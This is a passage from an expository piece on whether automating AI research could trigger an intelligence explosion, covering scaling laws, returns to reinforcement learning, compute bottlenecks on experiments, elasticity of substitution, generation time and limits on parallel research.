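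The formula answers Ord only if the error rate on each step falls much faster with added compute than loss on text does. Task length grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − p), where p is the accuracy on each step, so doubling the length requires halving the error rate. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent, for example, cuts mistakes to one-tenth and so allows tasks about ten times as long. If the error rate fell as slowly as loss did in Kaplan and colleagues' results, doubling task length would still take a million times the compute.

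Ho and colleagues compared capability scores with METR's time horizons and found that each equal rise in capability multiplied the horizon by about the same factor. By their formula, ten times the training compute makes the horizon about four times as long if capability rises at the average rate for Llama models, and about ten times as long if it rises by 15 points. On the higher estimate, the horizon grows roughly in proportion to compute, which is a much better return than the loss figures suggest. However, the models differed in their training methods as well as their compute, so the comparison can't show that compute alone would have had this effect.

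### Reinforcement learning

These scaling laws describe pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. The reward is often verifiable, meaning a program can check whether an attempt succeeded, for example by running tests on the model's code.

The return to this kind of training can look quite different. Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to compare training recipes. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems that a model solved:

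R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the level at which the curve flattens, and M is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain. B controls how steep the curve is. With invented values of 20 per cent for R₀, 60 per cent for A and 1 for B, raising compute from a tenth of M to M lifts success from about 24 to 40 per cent. The next tenfold increase lifts it to 56 per cent, and the one after that to just under 60. Khatri and colleagues found that some changes to the recipe raised the final level, while others mainly changed how quickly the model approached it.

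The curve flattens partly because no model can solve more than 100 per cent of the problems, which means even steady improvement must eventually level off on this scale. Ho and colleagues assume the same kind of curve for benchmark scores but let capability rise without limit. A curve that flattens well below 100 per cent is better evidence of a real limit, provided the problems contain no errors. Even then, the limit applies to one recipe and one starting model, and a better recipe may raise it.

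Ord made a separate estimate in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), using charts OpenAI published for its reasoning model o1. An improvement that took 100 times as much inference compute took about 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. He argues that companies could afford such increases at first because reinforcement learning had used so little compute. Suppose pre-training uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110, a second raises it to 200, and a third raises it to 1,100. Further gains would then be much harder to afford, even if each tenfold increase still brought the same improvement.

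His estimate relies on one company's charts for an early model, and newer methods may do better. Cunningham and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remained largely unpublished, so outsiders can't check how the most advanced models compare.

Reinforcement learning has produced large gains. DeepSeek made its R1 model by adding it to the training of the model behind DeepSeek-V3. According to Epoch AI, V3 scores 133 on the ECI and R1 scores 140. At 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, pre-training would have needed almost three times the compute to produce the same gain, or more than five times at the lower Llama slope. Some of R1's advantage comes from its longer reasoning before each answer.

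### Longer reasoning at run time

A company can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. In the o1 charts that Ord used, multiplying inference compute by the same factor again raised accuracy by roughly the same amount each time. But a company pays for training once, while it pays for longer reasoning with every answer.

OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of several models that spend more compute on each answer. Epoch AI scores GPT-5 Pro only 0.3 points above GPT-5, but GPT-5.2 Pro about 1.8 points above GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.5 Pro 3 points above GPT-5.5. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the improvement per unit of compute can't be calculated without figures for the extra compute.

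In automated research, longer reasoning also means that the same chips can run fewer AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues use older research to estimate how the quality of AI researchers trades off against their number. They suggest that one extra ECI point is worth running 16 to 35 per cent more copies. Fifteen points would then be worth 9 to 90 times as many copies, so the benefit of a tenfold increase in training compute could be worth many times the extra compute if the company ran the model enough. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the estimate is out of date and combines studies that used different tasks and models.

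### The price of a given result

The cost of achieving results that AI can already achieve has been falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the cost of running models on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, it estimated that better algorithms accounted for a factor of about three a year.

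The cost of staying at the frontier, however, has risen. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That spending also covers serving customers, so it isn't the cost of one better model. Spending can rise even as algorithms and chips improve, because companies use the savings to attempt something harder rather than to spend less.

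Falling prices also mean that the same chips can support more AI agents. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power supported almost twice as much work by agents as the year before. But this doesn't show that models that are better at research are becoming cheap to produce, because a thousand copies of last year's model may not be able to replace one model that can solve a harder problem.

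### Why the choice of scale matters

Whether returns are falling depends heavily on what counts as an equal improvement. The table shows how four measures change with each tenfold increase in training compute. The time-horizon figures use Ho and colleagues' formula.

| Measure | Effect of each tenfold increase | Size of successive gains |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, Kaplan and colleagues | falls by 11 per cent | shrinks |
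| Loss above the floor, Besiroglu and colleagues | falls by about 34 per cent | shrinks |
| ECI | rises by about 9 to 15 points | stays the same |
| Time horizon | becomes about 4 to 10 times as long | grows |

In almost every row, each extra chip adds less improvement than the last. The exception is the top of the range for time horizon, where task length grows in proportion to compute. But the industry has been growing by multiplying its compute, and the returns to each multiplication can appear to fall, hold steady or rise.

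Benchmark scores can't settle which scale is right. Epoch AI describes the ECI's scale as arbitrary, with no maximum score. For mathematical convenience, Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e^ECI, the exponential of the index. On that scale, the same data that gave the steady 15 points imply that 1 per cent more compute raises capability by about 6.5 per cent, which sounds like enormously increasing returns.

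The choice of scale matters much less if capability is only an intermediate step between effective compute and research. In an invented example, 1 per cent more effective compute adds 0.065 points on the ECI, and each point lets AI systems do 5 per cent more research, so they do about 0.3 per cent more research in total. If Epoch AI doubled every ECI score, the same increase in compute would add 0.13 points, but each point would be worth only 2.5 per cent more research, and the total would not change. It matters more whether that 0.3 per cent rises or falls as models improve. A straight line on the ECI can't show this, because the next 15 points might let a model run a whole research project alone, or might only help it with work it already does well.

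## Can AI researchers improve software without more computing power?

AI research requires experiments as well as thought. An AI system might propose a new training method in minutes, but testing it requires training a model, which takes chips. If the number of AI researchers rises a thousandfold while the stock of chips stays fixed, each researcher can use only a thousandth as much compute for experiments. The return to research, r, could look high even while most of the researchers were waiting for results.

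Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls limited computing power the best objection to an accelerating software-only loop, but concludes that the objection is unconvincing. According to the objection, once AI researchers wasted no experiments, they could learn more only by running more of them, and each improvement would need more experiments than the last because ideas get harder to find.

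AI companies use most of their research and development compute for work other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 10 per cent, paid for the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to scaling experiments, basic research, generating artificial training data and similar work. The estimate is approximate because it combines press reports of OpenAI's total spending with Epoch AI's own figures for what each released model cost to train. Epoch AI finds that even the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which can copy ideas from the leaders, spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

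These figures show that companies think experiments are worth paying for, but not how much less progress they would make with fewer experiments. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, so it has little reason to economise.

AI researchers also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the starting figure, so the share may still be small.

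### How well can thought replace experiments?

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. (This σ is unrelated to the S-shaped function in the ECI formula.) Suppose researchers' wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. If a company responds by using 2 per cent more compute per researcher, σ is 2. If it uses 0.5 per cent more, σ is 0.5.

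The usual formula for combining the two inputs keeps σ constant:

F = [γ·K^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

F is total research effort, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labour, human or AI. The weight γ (gamma) sets how much compute matters relative to labour at the start. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).

If σ is above 1, enough extra thought can make up for any shortage of experiments. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as researchers multiply. With K held at 1, F therefore cannot exceed γ^(1/ρ). For example, with equal weights (γ = 0.5), σ = 0.83 gives ρ = −0.2 and a ceiling of 0.5^(−5), or 32, so unlimited researchers of unlimited skill would speed up research at most 32-fold. At σ = 0.5, they would at most double its speed.

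The table uses equal weights and shows how much faster research would go with more researchers but no more compute.

| σ | 10 times as many researchers | 100 times | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

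Except at the bottom of the table, the value of σ makes little difference to the first tenfold increase, but it makes a very large difference after that. Forethought reports that estimates of σ from the wider economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the ceiling between twofold and a hundredfold. One estimate for US manufacturing is 0.7, close to the value in the fourth row.

The ceiling also depends on the weights. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimizes its costs, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity, which here is its weight at the starting point. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute is the other two-thirds, the ceiling at σ = 0.83 falls from 32 to under 8.

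### What scarce compute does to the feedback

With a ceiling on research effort, progress continues, but the feedback can't accelerate it indefinitely. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) replaced research labour with F in the Jones equation and worked out when growth would accelerate on a fixed stock of chips.

If σ is above 1, growth keeps accelerating only if r is above 1. If σ is below 1, growth keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then cause explosive growth without help from AI.

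At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, but adding researchers without adding compute still brings less than adding both. Growth accelerates only if r × (1 − γ) is above 1, where γ is compute's weight. If γ is two-thirds, the effective return to research is a third of its measured value, r. The two values of r from Cunningham and colleagues, about 1 and 2.1, would fall to about 0.33 and 0.7, both too low for acceleration. Forethought had already halved its range for r to account for scarce compute. Dividing it by three instead would have given about 0.3 to 1.3, and the top of that range is still high enough for acceleration.

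All of these calculations assume that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to run AI researchers but not the computing power needed for experiments. If experiments also need less, the cut may disappear.

### Estimating σ from four laboratories

Factories are a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI companies. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 firm-years, each covering one company in one year. If compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company should use more of it per employee, and the size of that response reveals σ:

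ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

The results depend on how K is defined. When Whitfill and Wu defined it as raw computing power, they estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, thought could easily replace compute, and a lack of experiments would not limit the software-only loop.

But larger models may need larger experiments, since a trial that was big enough to teach researchers a lot about GPT-2 might be far too small to guide the design of a current model. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. They estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve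 nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

The two versions lead to opposite conclusions about the same spending. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it. If raw compute is the input, companies bought far more of it as it became cheaper, as they would if it could replace researchers. If frontier experiments are the input, the price rose, because each new generation of models made a full-scale trial more expensive. Companies spent more on experiments anyway, as they would if the experiments were essential.

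Whitfill and Wu also allowed for possible errors in the data, which roughly doubled both standard errors. But the first estimate stays well above 1 and the second below it, so errors of that size can't explain the difference. They see merits in both versions. The first has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for training compute should not have changed the answer.

The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for it, so they relied on a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company always spent one-third as much compute on research as on training. Epoch AI discusses similar figures for that year, $3 billion of "compute to train models" and $1 billion of "research compute amortization", and says their meaning isn't entirely clear. It estimates that only 10 per cent of the money went on final runs, which implies that research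 received about nine times as much as final runs, not one-third as much.

Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio never changed, because the error would only shift the constant in the equation. A changing ratio is a bigger problem, particularly for the second version. The number of frontier experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so the assumption fixes it at one-third for every company in every year, and the data can't show how companies adjust it. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong".

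The staff figures don't separate researchers from other employees, and the analysis treats all researchers as equally good. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The results therefore leave σ almost as uncertain as before, but they show that much of the disagreement is about how large a useful experiment has to be.

### Getting more from each experiment

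Forethought thinks σ is higher in AI research than in most industries, probably between 0.83 and 1. One reason is that the industrial estimates usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, which makes different values of σ hard to tell apart. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers speeds up research 1.41-fold if σ is 1, 1.40-fold if it is 0.83 and 1.33-fold if it is 0.5. But if the number of researchers keeps growing while computing power stays fixed, the speed-up has no limit if σ is 1, a limit of 32-fold if it is 0.83 and a limit of 2-fold if it is 0.5. Predictions from such data about a thousandfold increase therefore depend almost entirely on the formula used.

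The industrial data also cover increases in the number of workers, not in their skill. Better AI researchers could choose more informative experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from each result. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. The survey was tiny and the answers were guesses, but they suggest that skill can make up for a good deal of missing compute.

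Forethought also argues that production methods can change. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers has too few machines for them, but over several years it can find ways of working that need fewer machines per person. AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. They could also turn to improvements that need few large experiments, such as better tools for an existing model. Scarce compute would stop progress only if all of these approaches needed more compute than was available.

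In principle, thought could replace compute completely, because an infinite number of AI researchers could do all the arithmetic of an experiment in their heads. Forethought accepts that this isn't practical. It also wouldn't help if the number of chips were fixed, because AI researchers run on chips too and would need far more computing power to imagine the calculation than a computer would need to do it.

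Forethought's remaining argument is that a maximum speed-up of less than tenfold is implausible, a judgement it reached after talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited skilled help. A maximum of tenfold or more would rule out many of the industrial estimates. But the maximum is itself in dispute, and Forethought grants that a sceptic could accept a low one.

The paper's overall estimate is a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware, despite the shortage of experiments. This threshold is so high that a loop that stopped after a thousandfold gain would count as a failure, even though it would still transform the field.

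### Can experiments shrink as software improves?

Algorithmic progress also reduces the compute that experiments need, and this reply could change the mathematics most. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. They may also run twice as many AI researchers. If both inputs double, research effort F doubles too, whatever the value of σ. If the two inputs keep growing together in this way, the loop accelerates whenever r is above 1, and the threefold cut disappears.

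More efficient algorithms let researchers run more full-scale experiments on the same compute only if the models they test stay at the old level of ability. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for its final training run and 300 for experiments, enough for three full-scale trials. Its algorithms then become twice as efficient. A trial at the old level now takes 50 units, so the company can run six. But if it uses the better algorithms to train a more capable model with the same 100 units, a full-scale trial of that model also takes 100 units, and the company can still run only three. Whitfill and Wu make this point about their second version, in which efficiency gains cancel out.

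Smaller trials are a way round this. If researchers can reliably predict the result of a full-scale run from trials a thousandth of the size, the same 300 units are enough for 3,000 trials instead of three. This fixed gain happens only once, so it doesn't change whether growth accelerates. To offset a growing number of researchers, AI systems would have to keep getting better at learning from small trials, so that the size of a useful trial kept shrinking relative to frontier runs.

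Forethought offers some historical evidence that researchers can improve software without more computing power. Over roughly the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did. This is a good argument against a σ close to zero for frontier experiments. It is less useful for predicting progress on a fixed stock of chips, because total compute was growing and may have contributed to some of the measured progress.

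### Gains that appear only at large scale

Small experiments are a good guide only if a method helps large models about as much as small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that this was true of most of the innovations they tested, but not of the most important one.

"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" examines an earlier estimate that the training efficiency of language models rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The researchers swapped one component or training method at a time for an alternative in small models and measured how much compute each model needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate gains would predict 21.7-fold. Even with published estimates for innovations the researchers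 hadn't tested, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

Next they trained models of different sizes and compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM, which processes text one token at a time. As compute (C) rose, the part of the loss above the floor fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the transformer and more slowly, in proportion to C^(−0.067), for the LSTM. These slopes imply that the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, even if the transformer itself doesn't improve. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the advantage at about 77-fold for 2017 compute budgets and, by extrapolation, more than 350-fold for 2023 budgets.

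Switching from Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between model size and training text to Hoffmann and colleagues' also mattered more at larger scales, and by 2023 it gave a gain of about 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88 per cent of the total gain of about 3,360-fold that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings as progress of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. Over ten years, those rates would compound to about 58-fold and about 9,500-fold. The latest version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper gives a lower frontier rate of about 2.1 times a year.

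The frontier figure is an extrapolation from tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters. In one check, changing the gap between the two slopes by 25 per cent in either direction moved the total gain from 3,360-fold to as little as 485-fold or as much as 35,860-fold. The work also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, because the transformer's advantage already grew within the range of the experiments.

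For a company with a fixed stock of chips, part of the measured progress would disappear. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of transformers that use mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only some of a model's parameters for each token. If each model uses more compute than the last, efficiency appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same models are always twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero. The first figure comes mostly from additional compute, which a software-only loop wouldn't have.

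This would also lower r. If research effort triples every year, frontier progress of 2.5 times a year implies an r of about 0.83, while the small-scale rate of 1.5 implies about 0.37. A company that stopped adding chips would still have very large computers, so 0.37 isn't a forecast of its r. But estimates of r that use frontier progress are probably too high for a loop without new chips.

Small experiments might miss the best ideas. The transformer's advantage was modest at the smallest scales, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that another design could be worse than existing ones in small trials but better in large ones. AI researchers would then need a large experiment to discover its advantage. Small trials would still work well for the many innovations whose benefits don't depend on scale, but those innovations brought less than a tenfold gain in total.

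### Were researchers looking for large-scale gains?

Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula to show what scale-dependence could do to the loop:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min means the smaller of the two. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further, to 20 or even a million, adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms.

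They also offer a more hopeful explanation of the same history. Companies knew they would have far more chips every year, so they looked for algorithms that would make good use of them and had little reason to look for ones that worked best on a fixed budget. They also couldn't have tested an algorithm that needed far more compute than anyone had. If new chips stopped arriving, researchers might turn to getting more out of small training runs, as university groups with small budgets already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that inventors work on whatever the current supply of inputs makes profitable.

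If this explanation is right, the slow progress at small scale reflects researchers' goals as well as what was possible. The explanation doesn't show that the untried improvements exist or would be large. University groups have had a strong reason to look for them for years, but with far fewer researchers than an automated workforce would provide. While the leading companies keep adding chips, their results can't show how much researchers could improve software without more computing power.

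### How to find out

The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measure each team's progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but expect it to be expensive, so they propose a cheaper version that uses AI labour instead of human researchers. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.

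The survey would show which input managers value more, but little about the ceiling. With equal weights, a manager would have to tell a 1.40-fold speed-up from a 1.41-fold one to distinguish a ceiling of 32 from no ceiling. A trial that gave some teams 100 times as much AI labour with the same experiment budget would be far more informative, because the predicted speed-ups are about 2-fold if σ is 0.5, 6-fold if it is 0.83 and 10-fold if it is 1.

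A different kind of test would check how well small experiments predict large ones. Researchers could develop methods using only small training runs, then measure how much of the improvement remains when they apply those methods to larger models. Outside researchers could do the early stages, but only a company with enough chips for a frontier training run could finish the test.

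## How much time must each round of improvement take?

Even a company with more than enough chips has to wait for its experiments and training runs to finish. A new model can't help design its successor until its own training ends. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one full round of improvement the "generation time".

Ord compares the loop to a microphone that picks up sound from its own speaker 30 metres away. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are so short that equations for smooth growth describe the noise well enough. In AI development a step can last months, but most models of the loop, including those built on the Jones equation, have no delay. In these models, each improvement adds to research ability as soon as somebody finds it.

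### Gains that arrive in rounds

A delay between rounds can keep capability from becoming infinite in a finite time. Suppose capability, A, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. With no delay, capability becomes infinite after one year. If the gains instead arrive once a year, each round adds A² to A, and capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. This is faster than any exponential, since the growth factor itself keeps rising, but capability is finite on every date.

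Total improvement can become infinite by some date only if the loop completes infinitely many rounds before then, because a finite number of finite gains adds up to a finite total, however large each gain is. The lengths of the rounds must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough to have a finite sum. If the rounds take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, halving each time, they take 24 months in total. If the nth round takes 12/n months, the lengths are 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, which also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit.

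Ord proves that growth of this kind becomes infinite by a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

Tₙ is the length of round n, and ΔAₙ is the capability gained in it. Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's two extreme examples, round n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies capability A by 2^A. In the other, round n takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second process reaches infinite capability in finite time.

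The theorem rules out infinite growth under certain conditions, but it doesn't rule out growth that would be explosive by any ordinary standard. Suppose A starts at 1 and the first round takes a month. After four rounds, or about two months, the process that never reaches infinity has taken A to a number with 620 digits. The process that does reach infinity has taken A to only about 3 by then, and needs more than eight years to reach infinity.

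Even without a delay, growth can be faster than exponential and never become infinite. If A grows at a rate of A × log(A), it rises as an exponential of an exponential but is finite at every date. Such growth is a narrow special case among smooth equations. When gains arrive in rounds with a minimum length, it occurs whenever the gain per round grows more than in proportion to A. Ord gives the easily misread example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the pattern continued, the growth rate would eventually exceed any fixed percentage, but the measure would never become infinite.

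Generation time is easily confused with doubling time, which can be much shorter. In the yearly example above, A doubled almost 11 times during the fifth year, or about once every five weeks, although each round still took a year. In the earlier example with a return to research of 1.5, efficiency became infinite after about 145 days. Under Ord's theorem, that can happen only if the delay between finding an improvement and using it also shrinks to zero.

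### Solomonoff's example, with a minimum round

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that meets both conditions. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI systems take over the research that keeps it doubling. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into four years.

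The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that infinitely many rounds can fit into a finite time even if the speed-up is slower than exponential. If the machines of generation n run n² times as fast as the first, and the first round takes two years, all the rounds together take about 3.3 years. If they run only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit.

Ord lists several reasons why this wouldn't work in practice. Moore's law has needed more and more researchers and capital, and factories need time to produce each new generation of chips. Suppose, then, that no doubling can take less than three months. The table shows computing speed as a multiple of its starting level.

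| Years elapsed | No feedback, doubling every two years | Each doubling takes half as long | The same, with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | 5.7 | | 512 |
| 6 | 8 | | 8,192 |

With the minimum time per round, growth settles at one doubling every three months, or 16-fold a year, compared with about 1.4-fold a year without feedback.

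Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time each round takes can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can already rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, in seconds. But a scaffold is a small part of what makes a system good at research, and Ord expects gains from rewriting it to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Better pre-training methods take months to produce gains, and replacing the current method of printing the most advanced chips could take decades.

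A minimum generation time prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but whether it also stops acceleration depends on the gain per round. In the table, each round brings one doubling, so growth becomes exponential once the rounds stop shrinking. If each round added only a fixed amount, growth would become linear. But in the earlier example, where each round added A², growth kept accelerating even though every round took a full year. Ord finds a constant percentage gain per round quite plausible. He describes a path where progress accelerates while automation shortens the rounds, continues at a fast exponential rate once they can't get any shorter, and levels off as capability nears a ceiling.

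A different model leads to a similar speed limit. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adapts an idea from epidemiology, where a disease spreads if each case causes more than one new case. His reproduction number, R, compares how much a small gain in capability helps later research with how much harder that research has become. The gain grows from cycle to cycle if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. The length of the cycle doesn't affect which of these happens, only how fast. As a company adds research effort, the growth rate of the gain approaches a maximum:

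maximum growth rate = ln(R) / τ

Here τ (tau) is the time an improvement takes to increase research ability. If R is 2 and τ is three months, a small gain at most doubles every three months, however much effort the company adds. If R is 1.1 with the same τ, the gain grows by at most 46 per cent a year. The formula describes small gains while R hardly changes, so it can't predict a whole explosion. Burtsev also shows that R falls back below 1 as research within one approach nears its limits.

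Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, according to Wiblin (2026), who interviewed him in July. His theorem isn't enough to support that view, since 16-fold growth a year would already be extraordinary.

### How much research can run in parallel?

A minimum round time restrains the loop more if something also limits what each round can achieve. One possible limit is that it is hard to give a huge workforce useful things to do at the same time. A country that doubles its factories, workers and materials can make at least twice as many goods, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because another copy of the same discovery has almost no value.

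Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that only so much research can usefully run in parallel. His example is a team of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the team, productivity won't double within ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

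The Jones equation has no such limit. Duplicated effort reduces the benefit of each extra researcher, but a large enough workforce could still reach any speed. Trammell instead counts the smaller of the research effort available and the effort that current tools, which he calls parallelization technology, can divide up, coordinate and put back together. If a company runs a million AI researchers but can keep only 100,000 of them usefully busy, adding another million won't speed up research until its tools improve.

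Many steps in AI research have to happen in order. A training run, for example, is a long chain of calculations in which later ones depend on earlier ones. More chips let a company run more chains side by side, but shortening a chain requires technical advances such as faster chips. A company also couldn't skip this process by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, storing all the possible versions would require a structure so large that light couldn't cross it in the age of the universe.

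The researchers also have to coordinate by making plans that don't overlap, learning from each other's results and combining their work. Sequential steps set a minimum length for each round, and the need to coordinate limits how much a larger workforce can add to it.

What happens next depends on how quickly the tools improve, and Trammell distinguishes three cases. An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 30 days, and each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers but makes the next doubling take 1.5 times as much work.

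| How the tools improve | Growth in usable researchers per doubling of efficiency | Length of the fifth doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as research effort grows | 2-fold | 9.5 days | accelerates as in the usual models |
| More slowly than research effort, but faster than ideas get harder to find | 1.7-fold | 18 days | accelerates more slowly |
| Only as fast as ideas get harder to find | 1.5-fold | 30 days | stays exponential |

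Only the last case prevents acceleration, and even then automation may raise the growth rate considerably. If the tools improved even more slowly, each doubling would take longer than the one before.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and they can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together when AI researchers replace human ones. Better tools can then raise the limit further. Anthropic's agent teams, for example, let one project use more AI agents productively at once. But making better tools is also a research problem, with steps that must be done in sequence and work that must be coordinated.

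Copies of one of today's AI models share the same biases, more so than members of a human team do, so a hundred copies may explore fewer ideas than a mixed group would. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to make AI teams more varied eventually. Progress could also speed up without adding AI researchers if each one became more skilled.

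The existence of a limit is hard to dispute, but nobody knows where it lies or how quickly it rises. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers usually held back past progress more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them, so historical data contain little information about the limit. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. The group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work would show the current limit. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise the limit.

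The time each round takes could change existing forecasts. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that full automation could make AI progress ten times faster within about 18 months, if returns to research stayed at their historical level and no other bottleneck appeared. They average estimates from three fields to get λ = 1.4 and β = 1.01. A λ above 1 means that extra researchers speed each other up, the opposite of the duplication Trammell describes. With λ lowered to 1 and the same return to research, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. If a limit on parallel work took effect early enough, the tenfold speed-up might never happen. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour.

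### Training each new model from scratch

The training run appears to be the most important slow step in the loop. Chan and colleagues say it can currently take three months or more. In their calculation, the first doubling of efficiency takes four and a half months, the third about two and a half, and the ninth about 15 days. By then, efficiency would double several times during a three-month run, so the methods used to train a model would be out of date before it was finished. A company could start the next run early, but a model still in training couldn't help design it.

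Tom Davidson of Forethought added retraining to a standard model of technological growth in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought describes as a rough research note. He concluded that if progress would accelerate without retraining, it would still accelerate with retraining, but more slowly.

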